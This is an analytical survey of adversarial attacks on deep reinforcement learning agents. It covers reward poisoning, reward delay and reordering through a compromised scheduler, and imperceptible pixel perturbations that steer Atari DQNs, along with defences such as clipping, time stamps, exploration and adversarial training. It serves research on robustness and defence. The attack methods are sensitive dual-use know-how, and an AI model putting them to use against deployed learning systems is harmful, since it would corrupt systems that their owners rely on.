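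The evasion attack with an expert reference policy had the most extreme results. With a budget of 4% of steps, or 3,200 changes, the dueling DQN in MountainCar scored −200. With 2%, or 1,600 changes, the double dueling DQN in Acrobot scored −500. These are the lowest possible scores in the two games, and each averages the best policy's score from ten runs, so no run can have produced a better policy at any evaluation. Measuring the best policy usually makes an attack look weaker than it is, so these scores are stronger evidence of the attack's effect.

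The MountainCar agents would probably have reached the hilltop without the attack, since unattacked agents scored near −100, although those scores come from practice runs and not from ten matched controls. The attack may have worked by keeping the agents from ever finding the hilltop. In MountainCar and Acrobot, every failed episode earns the same score, however close the agent came to the goal. If penalties keep an agent away from the goal early on, when it explores most, it has no successful episodes to learn from later. If this explanation is right, a budget of 2% to 4% would be too small in games with more frequent rewards.

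Xu and colleagues call an attack successful if the agent's average score is lower than both its score without an attack and its score under random corruption. By this standard, evasion with an expert or mediocre reference policy succeeded in every case they discuss in the main text. The other versions each failed against the double dueling DQN in one game:

- Evasion with a random reference policy failed in LunarLander.
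- The inducing attack failed in Acrobot.
- The promoting attack failed in CartPole.

The calculation for CartPole explains why the promoting attack failed. The theory also suggests why evasion failed in LunarLander. Evasion works only if every good policy often agrees with π†, but a random π† rules out just one of the four actions in each state, and the agent can probably land with the other three. The comparison is also less reliable in this game because the double dueling DQN scored only 154 points without an attack, below the 200 that count as solving the game.

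In MountainCar and Acrobot, the inducing attack did more damage than the promoting attack to the dueling DQN, but less to the double dueling DQN. Xu and colleagues think the double dueling DQN probably tries inferior actions more often, so it would incur more penalties and use up the attacker's budget sooner.

### How far the results reach

Xu and colleagues say that the attacker's total change to the rewards within an episode should not exceed the difference between the best and worst returns, but the limits they list exceed it in MountainCar (200 for a difference of 100) and Acrobot (500 for a difference of 400). In CartPole, the limit equals the difference, and the attack may need nearly all of it. With at most 500 points of penalties, the good policy in the earlier calculation would have a false return of 0 instead of −750, only slightly below the return of 20 for dropping the pole.

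The attacker also needs to know roughly how much returns vary in the game and how long an episode can last. Xu and colleagues always make the change to the reward larger than the difference between the best and worst returns divided by the length of the longest possible episode. They get these numbers from the rules of the games or by training good agents. An attacker without that information would have to guess, and could choose a penalty too small to work.

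They conclude that their attacks do not depend on similarity between the attacker's learning algorithm and the agent's. In the four control tasks, however, the two algorithms were dueling and double dueling DQNs, which have much in common. Their tests on simulated robots are better evidence because they used more varied pairs of algorithms.

Reward clipping could stop some of these attacks completely. In MountainCar, every reward is −1. An agent that clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1 after the attack would receive −1 whether or not the attacker had subtracted 2.5, so neither evasion nor inducing would have any effect. The same holds in Acrobot, except on the final step of a successful episode. The attacker could use bonuses instead, but clipping would limit each bonus to 2. Attacking agents that clip rewards, as many Atari DQNs do, may require a different method, and these experiments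 did not include Atari games.

Comparisons with earlier attacks also do not show how well the recipes work on DQNs. Sun and colleagues' attack applies only to agents that learn from data their current policy has just collected, whereas a DQN also learns from old transitions. Xu and colleagues compared that attack with evasion, using a random reference policy, on a simulated swimming robot trained with PPO, which learns only from data its current policy has just collected. The robot's average return during training was 30.07 with no attack, 25.49 under Sun and colleagues' attack and 14.75 under the evasion attack. The evasion attack took about two minutes to compute, while Sun and colleagues' attack took nearly two hours.

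### Imposing a chosen policy

*Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by two of the same researchers, turns the inducing attack into a targeted one. The attacker chooses π† for its behaviour, and the policy may perform well. The method is otherwise the same when the agent has a fixed set of actions, as a DQN does. The attacker subtracts Δ from the reward for every action except the target action. The name "adaptive target attack" comes from tasks with continuous actions, where the penalty grows with the distance from the target action. Unlike the adaptive attacks on tabular Q-learning, this attack does not adapt to what the agent has learned.

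The budget and the measure of success are different, however. The budget limits the size of each change and the total size of all changes, rather than the number of steps changed. Success is the share of training steps on which the agent takes the target action, so it depends on all of training, not just the best policy, and does not depend on the clean return.

The paper's guarantee assumes that efficient learners take the best action on nearly every training step in many games. Suppose that, with a probability of at least 99%, the agent departs from the target policy on at most 5% of steps in the false game. Then it departs on at most 6% of steps on average, and the total change is at most 0.06 × T × Δ. The paper assumes, rather than proves, that a DQN can learn the false game this well, and relies on experiments for support.

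The results for value-based agents come from MountainCar, Acrobot and CartPole. The last two have published numbers, with a penalty of 5 and targets that play at random, moderately well or expertly:

| Game and agent | Target policy | Agreement without attack | Agreement under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, double dueling DQN | Random | 32% | 98% |
| | Medium | 64% | 92% |
| | Expert | 67% | 91% |
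| CartPole, dueling DQN | Random | 47% | 89% |
| | Medium | 59% | 77% |
| | Expert | 56% | 76% |

The attacker changes the reward whenever the agent departs from the target, so these figures are also the share of steps with a changed reward. That share ranges from 2% for the random target in Acrobot to 24% for the expert target in CartPole. In CartPole, each change was five times the size of the true reward.

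The attack raised agreement with the random target by 66 percentage points in Acrobot, but raised agreement with the better targets in CartPole by only 18 to 20 points. Unattacked agents already behave somewhat like good policies, which leaves less room for the attack to increase agreement. More surprisingly, the CartPole agent followed the random target more closely than the expert one. A random policy soon drops the pole, so the agent may have to learn that policy's actions only for the few states near the start of an episode.

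The agreement rate during training also counts the actions the agent takes at random to explore. With three actions, a random choice differs from the target action two-thirds of the time, so a 2% disagreement rate in Acrobot means that the agent explored on no more than roughly 3% of steps on average. An agent that explored more would follow the target policy less often, and attacking it would require more reward corruption.

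The paper tested a double dueling DQN in MountainCar for 240,000 steps. Large enough penalties made the agent follow the target policy most of the time. With very small penalties, it behaved much like an unattacked agent, probably because the target policy was no longer the best one under the corrupted rewards. Zhang and colleagues had found similar limits for tabular agents.

The paper then capped the total change to the rewards and compared the attack with a *greedy* version that also adds Δ whenever the agent takes the target action. With changes of 3 and a cap averaging 0.3 per training step, the greedy attacker reaches the cap after 10% of training because it changes the reward at every step. The agent then receives the true rewards for target actions, which are lower than those it learned from, and soon abandons the target policy. The original attack never changes the rewards for target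 actions. When its penalties stop, the agent can detect the change only by trying other actions, so its agreement with the target policy declines late and slowly.

In the journal version, *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2025) call their attack the first universal black-box targeted attack on online reinforcement learning through rewards. The attacker in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* also started without any knowledge, but first needed a sequence of agents to explore the environment. Xu and Singh's attack works on a single agent without this preparation.

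### Exploration as a weakness and a defence

All these penalties last because the agent avoids actions that once looked poor. Cai, Zhu and Hu (2023), in *Reward poisoning attacks in deep reinforcement learning based on exploration strategies*, also link reward poisoning to the way agents explore. As a defence, Xu and colleagues suggest that an agent treat possible corruption as extra uncertainty about each action and keep trying promising actions for longer. Other researchers have built such methods for small tabular games, but Xu and colleagues leave a deep-network version to future work.

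More exploration would force the attacker to use more of its budget on penalties, and the agent would receive more true rewards once that budget ran out. Until then, the agent would also receive more false rewards, which it couldn't tell from true ones by repeating the action. The defence therefore works best against an attacker with a small total budget. It can't help an agent that learns from a fixed dataset, because that agent cannot explore. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) describes an attack on such agents that makes good policies in the data look bad and bad ones look good.

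## Delayed rewards in Pong and Breakout

The attackers in the previous cases changed the size of rewards. In *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who can only delay or drop them. Every reward the agent receives is a true reward from the game, so clipping gives no protection.

Sarkar and colleagues use the example of a car that learns to stay in its lane. Software computes the reward from camera and position data, and a scheduler decides when each computation runs. They assume that the attacker controls the scheduler, which they consider realistic for robots that run on ROS 2, a software framework that makes few security checks and lets users substitute a different scheduler. The attacker can also read the learner's memory, for example by monitoring the processor's cache, but can't write to it.

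### How a true reward misleads the agent

Suppose an agent plays these five steps of *Pong* and every reward arrives two steps late:

| Step | What happens | Agent's move | True reward | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ball passes the opponent | Stay | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | A new ball appears | Stay | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | The ball heads for the bottom corner | Up | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | The ball passes the agent | Up | −1 | 0 |
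| 5 | A new ball appears | Stay | 0 | 0 |

The agent stores each step with whatever reward has just arrived. With a delay of k steps, the DQN's target is therefore

rₜ₋ₖ + γ max Q(sₜ₊₁, a′)

The reward belongs to an action k steps earlier, while the next state belongs to the current action.

Let γ be 0.9. The players are evenly matched, so a new ball and a returned ball are both worth 0, and a ball out of reach is worth −1. With true rewards, the target for moving up on step 3 is 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. Moving down to return the ball is worth 0, so it is the better choice. With late rewards, the target for moving up is 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.1, so moving up looks better. The error then grows because losing the ball on step 4 now brings a reward of 0. The estimate for that step rises from −1 towards 0, which raises the target for step 3 towards 1.

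If the agent had lost the previous point, a −1 would have arrived on step 3 instead. Over many points, these late rewards partly cancel out, but a constant delay can still prevent learning. The agent receives 0 both when it wins a point and when it loses one, and soon afterwards the court is empty in either case. A network whose input is only the last few frames can't predict which reward is coming, unless it can infer this from the scoreboard. It therefore learns one average value for the empty court and passes that value back to winning and losing shots alike.

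*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes environments with delayed rewards as non-Markovian, meaning the current state no longer contains everything needed to predict the reward. This missing information probably explains much of the damage in *Pong*, though Sarkar and colleagues' experiments did not isolate the cause.

A fixed delay also produces few false rewards. In a 21–0 Pong win lasting 2,500 decisions, each point produces at most two, one at the decision where the reward should have arrived and one at the later decision where it does arrive. That is at most 42 false rewards, or 1.7% of the total, but the delay affects every reward that shows who won a point.

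Delaying rewards hardly changes the game's total reward, because only rewards still pending when the game ends are lost. Someone watching the training scores could therefore see that the agent was failing, but not why. In Everitt and colleagues' world with the corrupt tile, the failure was hidden because the observed rewards looked excellent.

### Reordering and shifting

Sarkar and colleagues let the attacker store recent rewards and delay each one by at most δ steps, where δ is usually eight. If the agent acts on every fourth frame, eight steps last about half a second. The attacker can interfere on every training step, whereas Xu and colleagues' attackers could change rewards on only a few percent of steps.

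In a *reward delay* attack, the attacker can store rewards, assign them to later steps in any order, and drop some of them. In the five-step sequence, the attacker could hold back the +1 from step 1, let the zeros from steps 2 and 3 through on time, and deliver the +1 on step 4, when the agent loses the ball.

A learner that puts secure time stamps on its data would detect that the reward from step 1 had arrived after the one from step 3. Sarkar and colleagues therefore also test a *reward shifting* attack, in which each reward sent must be newer than the last. The attacker can still delay every reward by three steps, so that the +1 again arrives when the agent loses the ball. The attacker can also drop some rewards, so that the remaining ones no longer line up with the actions that earned them.

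### Choosing which reward to send

In the untargeted attack, the attacker wants the trained agent to choose actions with low true value. Sarkar and colleagues write this as minimizing

Σ π̃(s, a) Q_T(s, a)

where the sum runs over the actions, π̃ is the policy learned under attack, and Q_T is the Q-network that the agent would have learned without it. If Q_T gives 1.0 for moving the paddle in some state and 0.2 for leaving it still, the attacker wants the agent to leave it still.

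In the targeted attack, the attacker lists one or more acceptable actions for each state. The attack succeeds in a state if the agent gives a listed action a higher Q-value than every unlisted action.

Both goals concern the agent at the end of training, but the attacker has to choose a reward at every step. If the attacker learned only from the final result, it would itself face a severe delayed-reward problem, because a whole training run would provide only one piece of feedback on all those choices.

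Sarkar and colleagues solve this with a stand-in score that the attacker can calculate immediately. The attacker knows the learner's current Q-values and its update rule, so it can predict how the Q-values would change after an update with a given reward. For the untargeted attack, the score is

−Σ π̃ₜ₊₁(s, a) Qₜ(s, a)

Here Qₜ is the learner's current estimate, and π̃ₜ₊₁ is the softmax probability of each action after the predicted update. Suppose the current Q-values for two actions are 1.0 and 0.2. If the update leaves them unchanged, the first action has a probability of 69%, and the score is −(0.69 × 1.0 + 0.31 × 0.2) = −0.75. If a badly timed reward would push the first action's estimate down to 0, that action's probability falls to 45% and the score rises to −0.56, which the attacker prefers.

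This score encourages the attacker to undo what the learner has learned so far. Early in training, some of that may be wrong, so undoing it could help the learner. The prediction is also imperfect because it uses the most recent transitions, while the real learner trains on a random sample from its replay memory.

For the targeted attack, the stand-in score is +1 if the predicted update moves the action probabilities closer to the target and −1 if it moves them further away. Sarkar and colleagues measure the distance by cross-entropy, which for a single target action is the negative logarithm of its probability. The score doesn't depend on the size of the change, so raising the target action's probability from 30% to 31% earns the same score as raising it from 30% to 60%.

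The attacker is itself a DQN. It observes the latest transition, the stored rewards and the victim's Q-values, picks a reward to send, and learns from its stand-in score while the victim trains.

Sarkar and colleagues also test a targeted attack that follows a simple rule and needs no learning:

- If the learner prefers the target action in a target state, the attacker sends the highest stored reward.
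- If the learner prefers another action there, the attacker sends the lowest.
- In all other states, the attacker sends a random stored reward.

The rule depends on the action the learner prefers, which is not always the one it takes. If the learner prefers to stay still but moves up to explore, the attacker rewards moving up. This distinction matters less once the learner rarely explores.

### Untargeted results

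The learner was a double DQN with a dueling network. After every training episode, Sarkar and colleagues measured its score in separate test games. They compared their attack with a fixed delay of eight steps and with a random attack, which sends a random stored reward at each step.

Each of the three attacks left the agent playing no better than random, with scores close to −21 in *Pong* and close to zero in *Breakout*. With normal training, the agent performed very well.

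The designed attack did about as much damage as the two simple ones, but all three pushed the score to the bottom of the scale, so the experiment can't show which is strongest. Doubling the maximum delay δ from 8 to 16 made the untargeted attack only slightly more effective, but again little score was left to lose. Testing maximum delays of one, two or four steps would show how much delay the agent can tolerate and whether planning helps when the attacker has less freedom.

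Sarkar and colleagues then attacked agents that had already learned to play. The agents' scores fell quickly as training continued, which the paper describes as exponential decay, and the simple attacks again worked as well as the designed one. An agent attacked from the start might fail only because it never learns to score, as may have happened in Xu and colleagues' MountainCar experiments. The trained agents could already win points and hit bricks, so the attack must have worked in another way. The right control for this test is a trained agent that continues training with correctly timed rewards, because DQNs sometimes get worse without an attacker.

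### Targeted results

In both games, the attacker wanted the agent to keep its paddle still in certain target states and did not care what it did elsewhere. Sarkar and colleagues chose these states by training a separate agent without interference and selecting the states in which that agent would move. The success rate was the share of visits to target states in which the attacked agent stayed still.

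The designed attack had a much higher success rate than the best simple baseline in both games, and its success rate increased during training. The rule-based attack was also highly effective. The baselines' success rates stayed roughly constant or, in *Pong*, fell slightly. Changing the maximum delay made no difference. The paper plots the success rates as curves without giving their values and does not report how many training runs each curve includes.

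An agent acting at random would have a substantial success rate in these games. *Breakout* is usually played with four joystick actions, and two of them, doing nothing and pressing the button, leave the paddle where it is. A random agent would succeed 25% of the time if only one of these counts as a success, or 50% if both do. In *Pong*, which usually has six actions, it would succeed 17% or 33% of the time.

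Even a large lead over the baselines does not prove precise control, because the attack may have left the paddle motionless everywhere. The clean return would not show whether this happened here, because an agent that stayed still only in the target states would also score poorly. A better test would be a target that required the agent to move normally in some states and stay still in others.

### Why control was harder than damage

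The difference between the two goals is clearest with random reordering, which ruined the agent's score but did not steer it towards the target action. An attacker can lower the score just by breaking the link between actions and rewards, since most policies score poorly. Imposing a chosen action requires creating a new link, so the right reward must be in the store when the agent reaches a target state.

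Nonzero rewards are scarce in *Pong*. A game has at most 41 points, and each point gives one nonzero reward, which the attacker can use once and must send within eight steps. In a game of 2,500 decisions, the store therefore contains a nonzero reward on at most 328 steps, or 13%. A longer maximum delay lets the attacker choose from more steps when placing each reward but does not add rewards, which could explain why changing δ did not affect the success rate.

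The supply of rewards also depends on how the agent plays. *Breakout* has no negative rewards, so the attacker can discourage movement only by withholding points for moving and giving them for staying still. But an agent that keeps its paddle still soon stops hitting bricks, and the store then contains only zeros. In *Pong*, a motionless agent keeps losing points, so the attacker has a steady supply of −1s to attach to any movement. The attack should therefore be easier to sustain in *Pong*, though the experiments did not test this explanation.

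An attacker who can change the size of rewards, as in Xu and Singh's targeted attack, does not have this supply problem.

### How far the results reach

The experiments cover two games and one kind of learner, and there seems to be no published replication. Wu and colleagues cite the attack in their 2025 survey, but the more recent studies of delayed rewards described below don't involve an attacker.

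The designed attacks rely on the assumption that the attacker can read the learner's memory. A fixed delay and random reordering do not need this access, yet they reduced the scores about as much. An untargeted attacker therefore needs no knowledge of the agent or the game. The targeted attack needs more knowledge than the threat model implies, because its target states come from an agent trained on the same game without interference.

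Evidence from other tasks suggests that a fixed delay is not always so harmful. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) delayed rewards by up to 100 steps in four simulated control tasks. They trained two algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, with five seeds per task. In most tasks, performance dropped significantly only when the delay approached 100 steps, and delays in observations or actions did more harm. The exception was humanoid walking, where performance fell quickly as the reward delay increased.

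Two differences could explain why delayed rewards affected these agents less than the DQNs. In the control tasks, rewards come on almost every step and usually change gradually, so a late reward is often close to the correct one. In *Pong*, a reward of 1 arrives among hundreds of zeros. D4PG also adds up the rewards from several steps before it uses an estimate of future value, whereas Sarkar and colleagues' DQN used only one reward in each target. If the number of steps exceeds the delay, the late reward still counts towards the action that earned it.

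An agent that learned from whole-episode returns would lose even less information. With γ = 0.99, a delay of eight steps multiplies a reward's contribution by 0.99⁸, or about 0.92, and the reward stays in the same episode unless it was earned in the last few steps. *Read and Reap the Rewards* (2023) uses a version of *Breakout* in which the agent receives its entire score at the end of the game. According to the paper, this makes learning harder but does not change the agent's task.

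Some methods try to identify which earlier step earned a delayed reward. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) tested two of them on a watch-repair task in which a decision at the start determines a reward 50 steps later. One, RUDDER, trains a network to predict the final return from each partial episode and credits every step with the change in the prediction. The other, Selvakumar's own method, tests which parts of the state the agent's actions control and credits only the steps where those parts change. Over 20 seeds, Selvakumar's method took an average of 1,532 episodes to reach about 95% correct decisions, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. Both methods rely on the episode's total reward, which stays almost the same when rewards are reordered but not when they are dropped. The task has only a few state variables, so the result is weak evidence of how either method would perform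 on Atari screens.

These comparisons make the fixed-delay result in *Breakout* surprising. Eight steps after a brick breaks, the ball is probably still on its way down, so the screen shows that the agent has just hit something. The agent should be able to associate the late reward with a falling ball and pass its value back to the shot. The empty court in *Pong* provides no such clue, but scores collapsed in both games. A replication could begin with short fixed delays in *Breakout*. It could also use *MDP Playground* (2019), a set of artificial tasks with adjustable delays on which its developers trained DQNs.

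### Time stamps and matching

Sarkar and colleagues tested the order-preserving attack to find out whether time stamps protect the learner. The attacker waited until eight rewards had accumulated, dropped some of the oldest and released the rest in order. In the baseline, the number dropped was random.

The untargeted attack still reduced the score in *Pong* to about −20, so the agent won roughly one point per game. In *Breakout*, the score remained far below that of an unattacked agent. Trained agents also lost their skill, even when the attacker dropped rewards at random. This time, the designed attack did noticeably more damage than the random one, and the gap grew during training, so planning seems to help when the attacker has less freedom. The targeted version also had a higher success rate than random shifting in both games.

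Checking the order of rewards is therefore not enough. The learner could also compare each reward's time stamp with the time of the action the reward is about to be paired with. In the five-step sequence, a +1 stamped "step 1" would not match the action on step 4, even if all the rewards arrived in order. This works only if the stamp records when the sensors collected the data. If it records when the software computed the reward, an attacker who controls the scheduler also controls the stamp.

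Once the learner knows which action a reward belongs to, it can simply wait. Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026), in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a grid where two Q-learning agents must stand on their targets at the same time. Each step costs 1 point, and success earns 10. The researchers delayed every reward by k steps and compared three ways of handling the delay:

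- The agents paired each reward with the current step and lost the last k rewards when the episode ended. They learned very poorly because the 10 points for success never arrived.
- The agents also processed the rewards left over at the end, but still paired them with the wrong actions. They learned from the final reward but remained worse than agents without a delay.
- The agents held each transition until its own reward arrived. Their learning recovered to the level without a delay.

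The last method only needs enough memory to hold k transitions. A DQN could use it by keeping new transitions out of the replay memory until they are complete. *Opportunistic View Materialization with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) suggests that the wait itself may do little harm. It describes DQM, a system that learns which query results a database should keep for reuse. In a run of 1,000 queries, DQM performed almost as well when complete, correctly paired experiences arrived up to 200 steps late. Its performance changed drastically at a delay of 500 because half of the experiences arrived too late to use.

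Waiting does not help with a reward that the attacker has dropped. The learner could discard the incomplete transition, but the attacker could then control which experiences it learns from, for example by dropping the reward for every point the agent wins. Counting the missing rewards would at least show that something was wrong. The learner could also estimate them. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) does this for bookings that customers may change or cancel up to 14 steps later. Its Q-learning agent uses a model of customer choices to estimate the delayed part of the reward when it makes the decision. Such estimates depend on the model's accuracy, and an attacker might be able to corrupt the data behind the model.

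Matching rewards to actions is harder when several delayed rewards arrive as one sum. The bookings example has this problem because the cash received each day includes the effects of earlier decisions. *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward* (2023) analyses learners that see only such totals. Time stamps on the totals would not show how much of each total came from which action, so the learner would need a separate stamp for each part of the reward before the parts are added together.

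## Altered game frames during training

The attacks described so far gave the agent false or late rewards. An attacker can instead alter only the game frames the agent sees. Two studies from 2017 did this to DQNs, using pixel changes that a person would hardly notice, unlike the visible triggers that activate a backdoor.

### How small changes mislead a Q-network

A DQN usually takes four frames of 84 by 84 pixels as input, or 28,224 numbers. Suppose these run from 0 to 1, and changing any one of them by 0.004 shifts the best action's lead over the runner-up by 0.00004. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.004, each in the direction that shrinks the lead, reduces it by 28,224 × 0.00004, or about 1.13. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the lead by 0.00004 × √28,224, or about 0.007.

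The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) uses the network's gradient to find the harmful direction for every pixel in one calculation, then moves each pixel by the maximum allowed amount. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, compared FGSM with random noise on a *Pong* agent trained with A3C, which learns from fresh experience rather than a replay memory. Random noise of up to 0.02 had little effect, but FGSM made the agent fail with much smaller changes. *Adversarial attack and defense in reinforcement learning* shows a similar case in which a DQN should move its paddle down but does nothing after an FGSM change.

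During training, the agent also stores the altered frames. Each one enters the replay memory twice, as the next state s′ of one transition and as the starting state s of the following one. Suppose the ball is approaching, and the network estimates values of 1.0 for moving up and 0.2 for staying still on the true frame, but 0.5 and 0.6 on the altered one. With γ = 0.9 and no reward, the target for the previous action is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 instead of 0.9, so the agent underrates an action that was fine. If the altered values were 1.0 and 1.3, the agent would still make the wrong move, but the target would be 1.17, so it would overrate the previous action.

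In the following transition, the agent stays still on the altered frame and misses the ball. The update lowers the estimate for staying still on that frame, which is correct because the reward and the outcome are real. The agent thus learns to cope with the attack from this part of the corrupted data. If the attacker always altered a given frame in the same way, the agent would only have to learn a game with slightly different pictures. But an FGSM attacker with access to the network can recalculate the alterations whenever the weights change.

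### Steering a Pong agent towards losing

In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) tried to make a DQN learn a policy chosen by the attacker. The agent played a Python version of *Pong* with three actions and a modest computer opponent. Without an attack, it took about 1.5 million training iterations to win 51% of the time.

The attacker sees the agent's states, actions and rewards, and can change pixels but not the score. The attacker also knows the reward function and roughly how often the target network is refreshed, but not the agent's architecture or weights. Before the attack, the attacker trains a DQN on the negative of the game's score to obtain a target policy that plays to lose. The attacker also sets up a replica of the agent's network with random weights. Then, at every step, the attacker does the following:

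1. Look up the action that the losing policy would take in the next state.
2. Use the replica to calculate a pixel change that makes this action look best.
3. Train the replica on the altered state and show that state to the agent.

This attack works only if changes calculated for one network also mislead another. In a preliminary test on 100 observations from the replay memory, more than 70% of the changes calculated for one DQN also affected a second. The two networks had similar architectures and learned from the same stored experience, which probably made the changes more likely to transfer. For the main attack, Behzadan and Munir used the Jacobian saliency map algorithm, which picks out the most influential pixels. Its changes had always succeeded against the network they were calculated for, whereas FGSM's success rate fell by about one percent for every 100,000 observations of training.

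In *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017), the rewards of an attacked agent and an unattacked agent diverged at 12 epochs. The attacked agent's reward dropped below the other's, and it kept losing for the rest of the experiment.

The agent's losses are evidence that the attack harmed its learning, but they do not show that it learned the attacker's policy, because an agent that has learned nothing also loses at *Pong*. Behzadan and Munir did not report how often the agent's actions matched that policy, and they reported no repeat runs or comparison with random pixel changes. A more distinctive target policy, such as keeping the paddle in the top half of the court, would have been a better test.

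### Altering only some of the frames

In Behzadan and Munir's second study, *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, the attacker tries to make the agent choose any action except the correct one, and no longer tries to impose a policy. It knows the agent's weights at every step and uses FGSM to change each pixel by at most 0.004, which is about one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

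They trained DQNs on the Atari games *Breakout* and *Pong* until the scores had almost stopped improving. Training then continued while the attacker altered each observation with a fixed probability p. Both games showed the same pattern:

| Observations altered (p) | Transitions with no altered observation | Return during training under attack | Return afterwards on unaltered frames |
|---|---|---|---|
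| 20% | 64% | Fell, then recovered | Almost as high as the original agent's |
| 40% | 36% | Fell, then recovered | Almost as high as the original agent's |
| 80% | 4% | Fell without recovering | Severely reduced |
| 100% | 0% | Fell without recovering | Severely reduced |

The second column is derived from p and does not come from the study. A transition contains two observations, so both are unaltered with probability (1 − p)².

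The paper plots the returns as curves and does not state how far they fell or for how long. It describes the returns at 20% and 40% as declining almost steadily to a minimum and then recovering. The highest percentage at which agents can recover could lie anywhere between 40% and 80%, and the agents at 80% and 100% might have recovered with more training.

### Disturbed play and damaged learning

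The returns in the third column come from games in which the attacker was still altering frames, so disturbed play may account for part of each drop. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports an extreme example in which a normally trained DQN won *Pong* 21–0 on unaltered frames but, with the same weights, lost 0–21 when an attacker altered every frame by at most 1/255.

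The effect on play also depends on which frames the attacker alters. When Kos and Song altered every tenth frame, or about 125 per game, their trained agent played nearly as well as before. The attack was very effective when they altered about 120 frames per game but chose moments when the agent expected a high reward. Behzadan and Munir's attacker chose frames at random, so altering 20% of them may have had only a modest direct effect on play.

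Disturbed play should lower the score as soon as the attack begins, while damage to learning should lower it gradually. Each point on the second study's curves is an average over the last 100 games, so even a sudden drop would look like a steady decline for 100 games, or about 250,000 decisions if a game of *Pong* lasts 2,500. The steady decline in that study is evidence of damaged learning only if it lasts longer than this.

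The test on unaltered frames is much better evidence. At 80% and 100%, the agents played badly even without the attacker, so the attack had damaged what they had learned. At 20% and 40%, they had kept or regained almost all of their skill by the end. This test does not measure how much of the temporary fall came from damaged learning. Behzadan and Munir could have found out by saving a copy of each agent at its lowest point and testing it on unaltered frames.

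### The replay-memory explanation

Behzadan and Munir's idea that agents recover only once the replay memory holds enough altered frames cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose the memory holds a million transitions and p is 80%. After half a million steps, 40% of the observations in memory are altered, which is the highest share that an agent attacked at 40% ever reaches. If recovery only required enough altered frames, the agents attacked at 80% and 100% should have recovered first.

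Behzadan and Hsu (2019) argue in *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration* that the bias in the Q-value updates shrinks over time only if the agent becomes more likely to draw unaltered transitions from memory. They reduce this condition to p < 0.5 for an untargeted attacker and uniform sampling.

That limit fits the 2017 results, but so would any other limit between 0.4 and 0.8. The derivation is also doubtful. When an attack begins, the memory contains only unaltered transitions, and their share then falls until the memory has been completely replaced. Because this share never rises, the original condition would rule out recovery at any p above zero.

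They attacked trained CartPole agents at the same four rates and again found that agents recovered at 20% and 40% but not at 80% or 100%. At the two higher rates, the score peaked early in the attack, then collapsed after about 50,000 steps. The memory held 50,000 transitions, so the last unaltered experience from before the attack disappeared at about that point. This old experience apparently protected the agents until it ran out, which differs from its role in the 2017 explanation.

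Kos and Song's results also suggest that recovery does not depend on a replay memory. They retrained their A3C agent while altering every frame, and it regained good performance. They do not say whether they recalculated the attack as the agent learned, so the agent may have faced an easier task than the DQNs.

Varying the size of the memory would test this directly. If memory size controls the timing, agents with memories of 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 transitions should collapse or recover at proportionally different times.

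### Random actions and noisy weights

In their first study, Behzadan and Munir suspected that the attack gets easier as agents take fewer random actions, and proposed adjusting exploration to the agent's performance. Their second study compared ε-greedy exploration with NoisyNet, which adds random noise to the network's weights and learns how much noise to add. A NoisyNet agent always takes the highest-rated action, but the noise changes which action that is.

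At 20% and 40%, the ε-greedy agents' returns did not fall as low, but the NoisyNet agents began to recover sooner. In a later test of the trained agents, the attacker altered every frame, and the ε-greedy agents did better. Behzadan and Munir suggest that the ε-greedy agents' longer decline gave them more practice on altered frames.

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, reached a different conclusion. They used the replica attack from the first study on three Atari games, this time with FGSM and changing each pixel by at most 1/255. The ordinary DQNs got steadily worse. The NoisyNet agents held up much better, and the attack hardly affected them in *Assault*.

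The attacker's knowledge could explain part of the difference. In the 2018 study, the attacker calculated changes on a replica of the agent, and random noise in the agent's weights may make such changes less likely to transfer. In the second 2017 study, the attacker could read the agent's actual weights, so the noise offered no such protection. But the NoisyNet agents in the 2018 study also did better in tests where the attacker had full knowledge, which this explanation does not cover. Those agents had trained without an attack, and there were only two of each kind per game, so chance may have played a part.

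Behzadan and Hsu tried a third method, which explores low-rated actions more often because an attacker would want to induce them. In CartPole, training was more stable than with ε-greedy exploration, and a learned attacker did less damage to the resulting agent. They didn't test it on Atari games.

### Recovery against stronger attacks

In the second study, agents trained on altered frames also coped better than ordinary agents when the attacker later altered every frame, which is the result the study's title refers to. Later researchers therefore mostly treated the method as a defence. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), for example, describes it as a form of adversarial training, in which an agent practises on attacks to learn to resist them.

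Zhang, Chen and colleagues retested this defence by attacking half of the frames during training. For the final test, they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves the pixel changes over several small steps instead of making one large one. The pixel limit was 1/255, and the scores are averages over 50 games:

| Game | Normal agent, unaltered frames | Normal agent, every frame attacked | Agent trained under attack, unaltered frames | Agent trained under attack, every frame attacked |
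|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 21.0 | −21.0 | 10.1 | −21.0 |
| *Freeway* | 34.0 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 |
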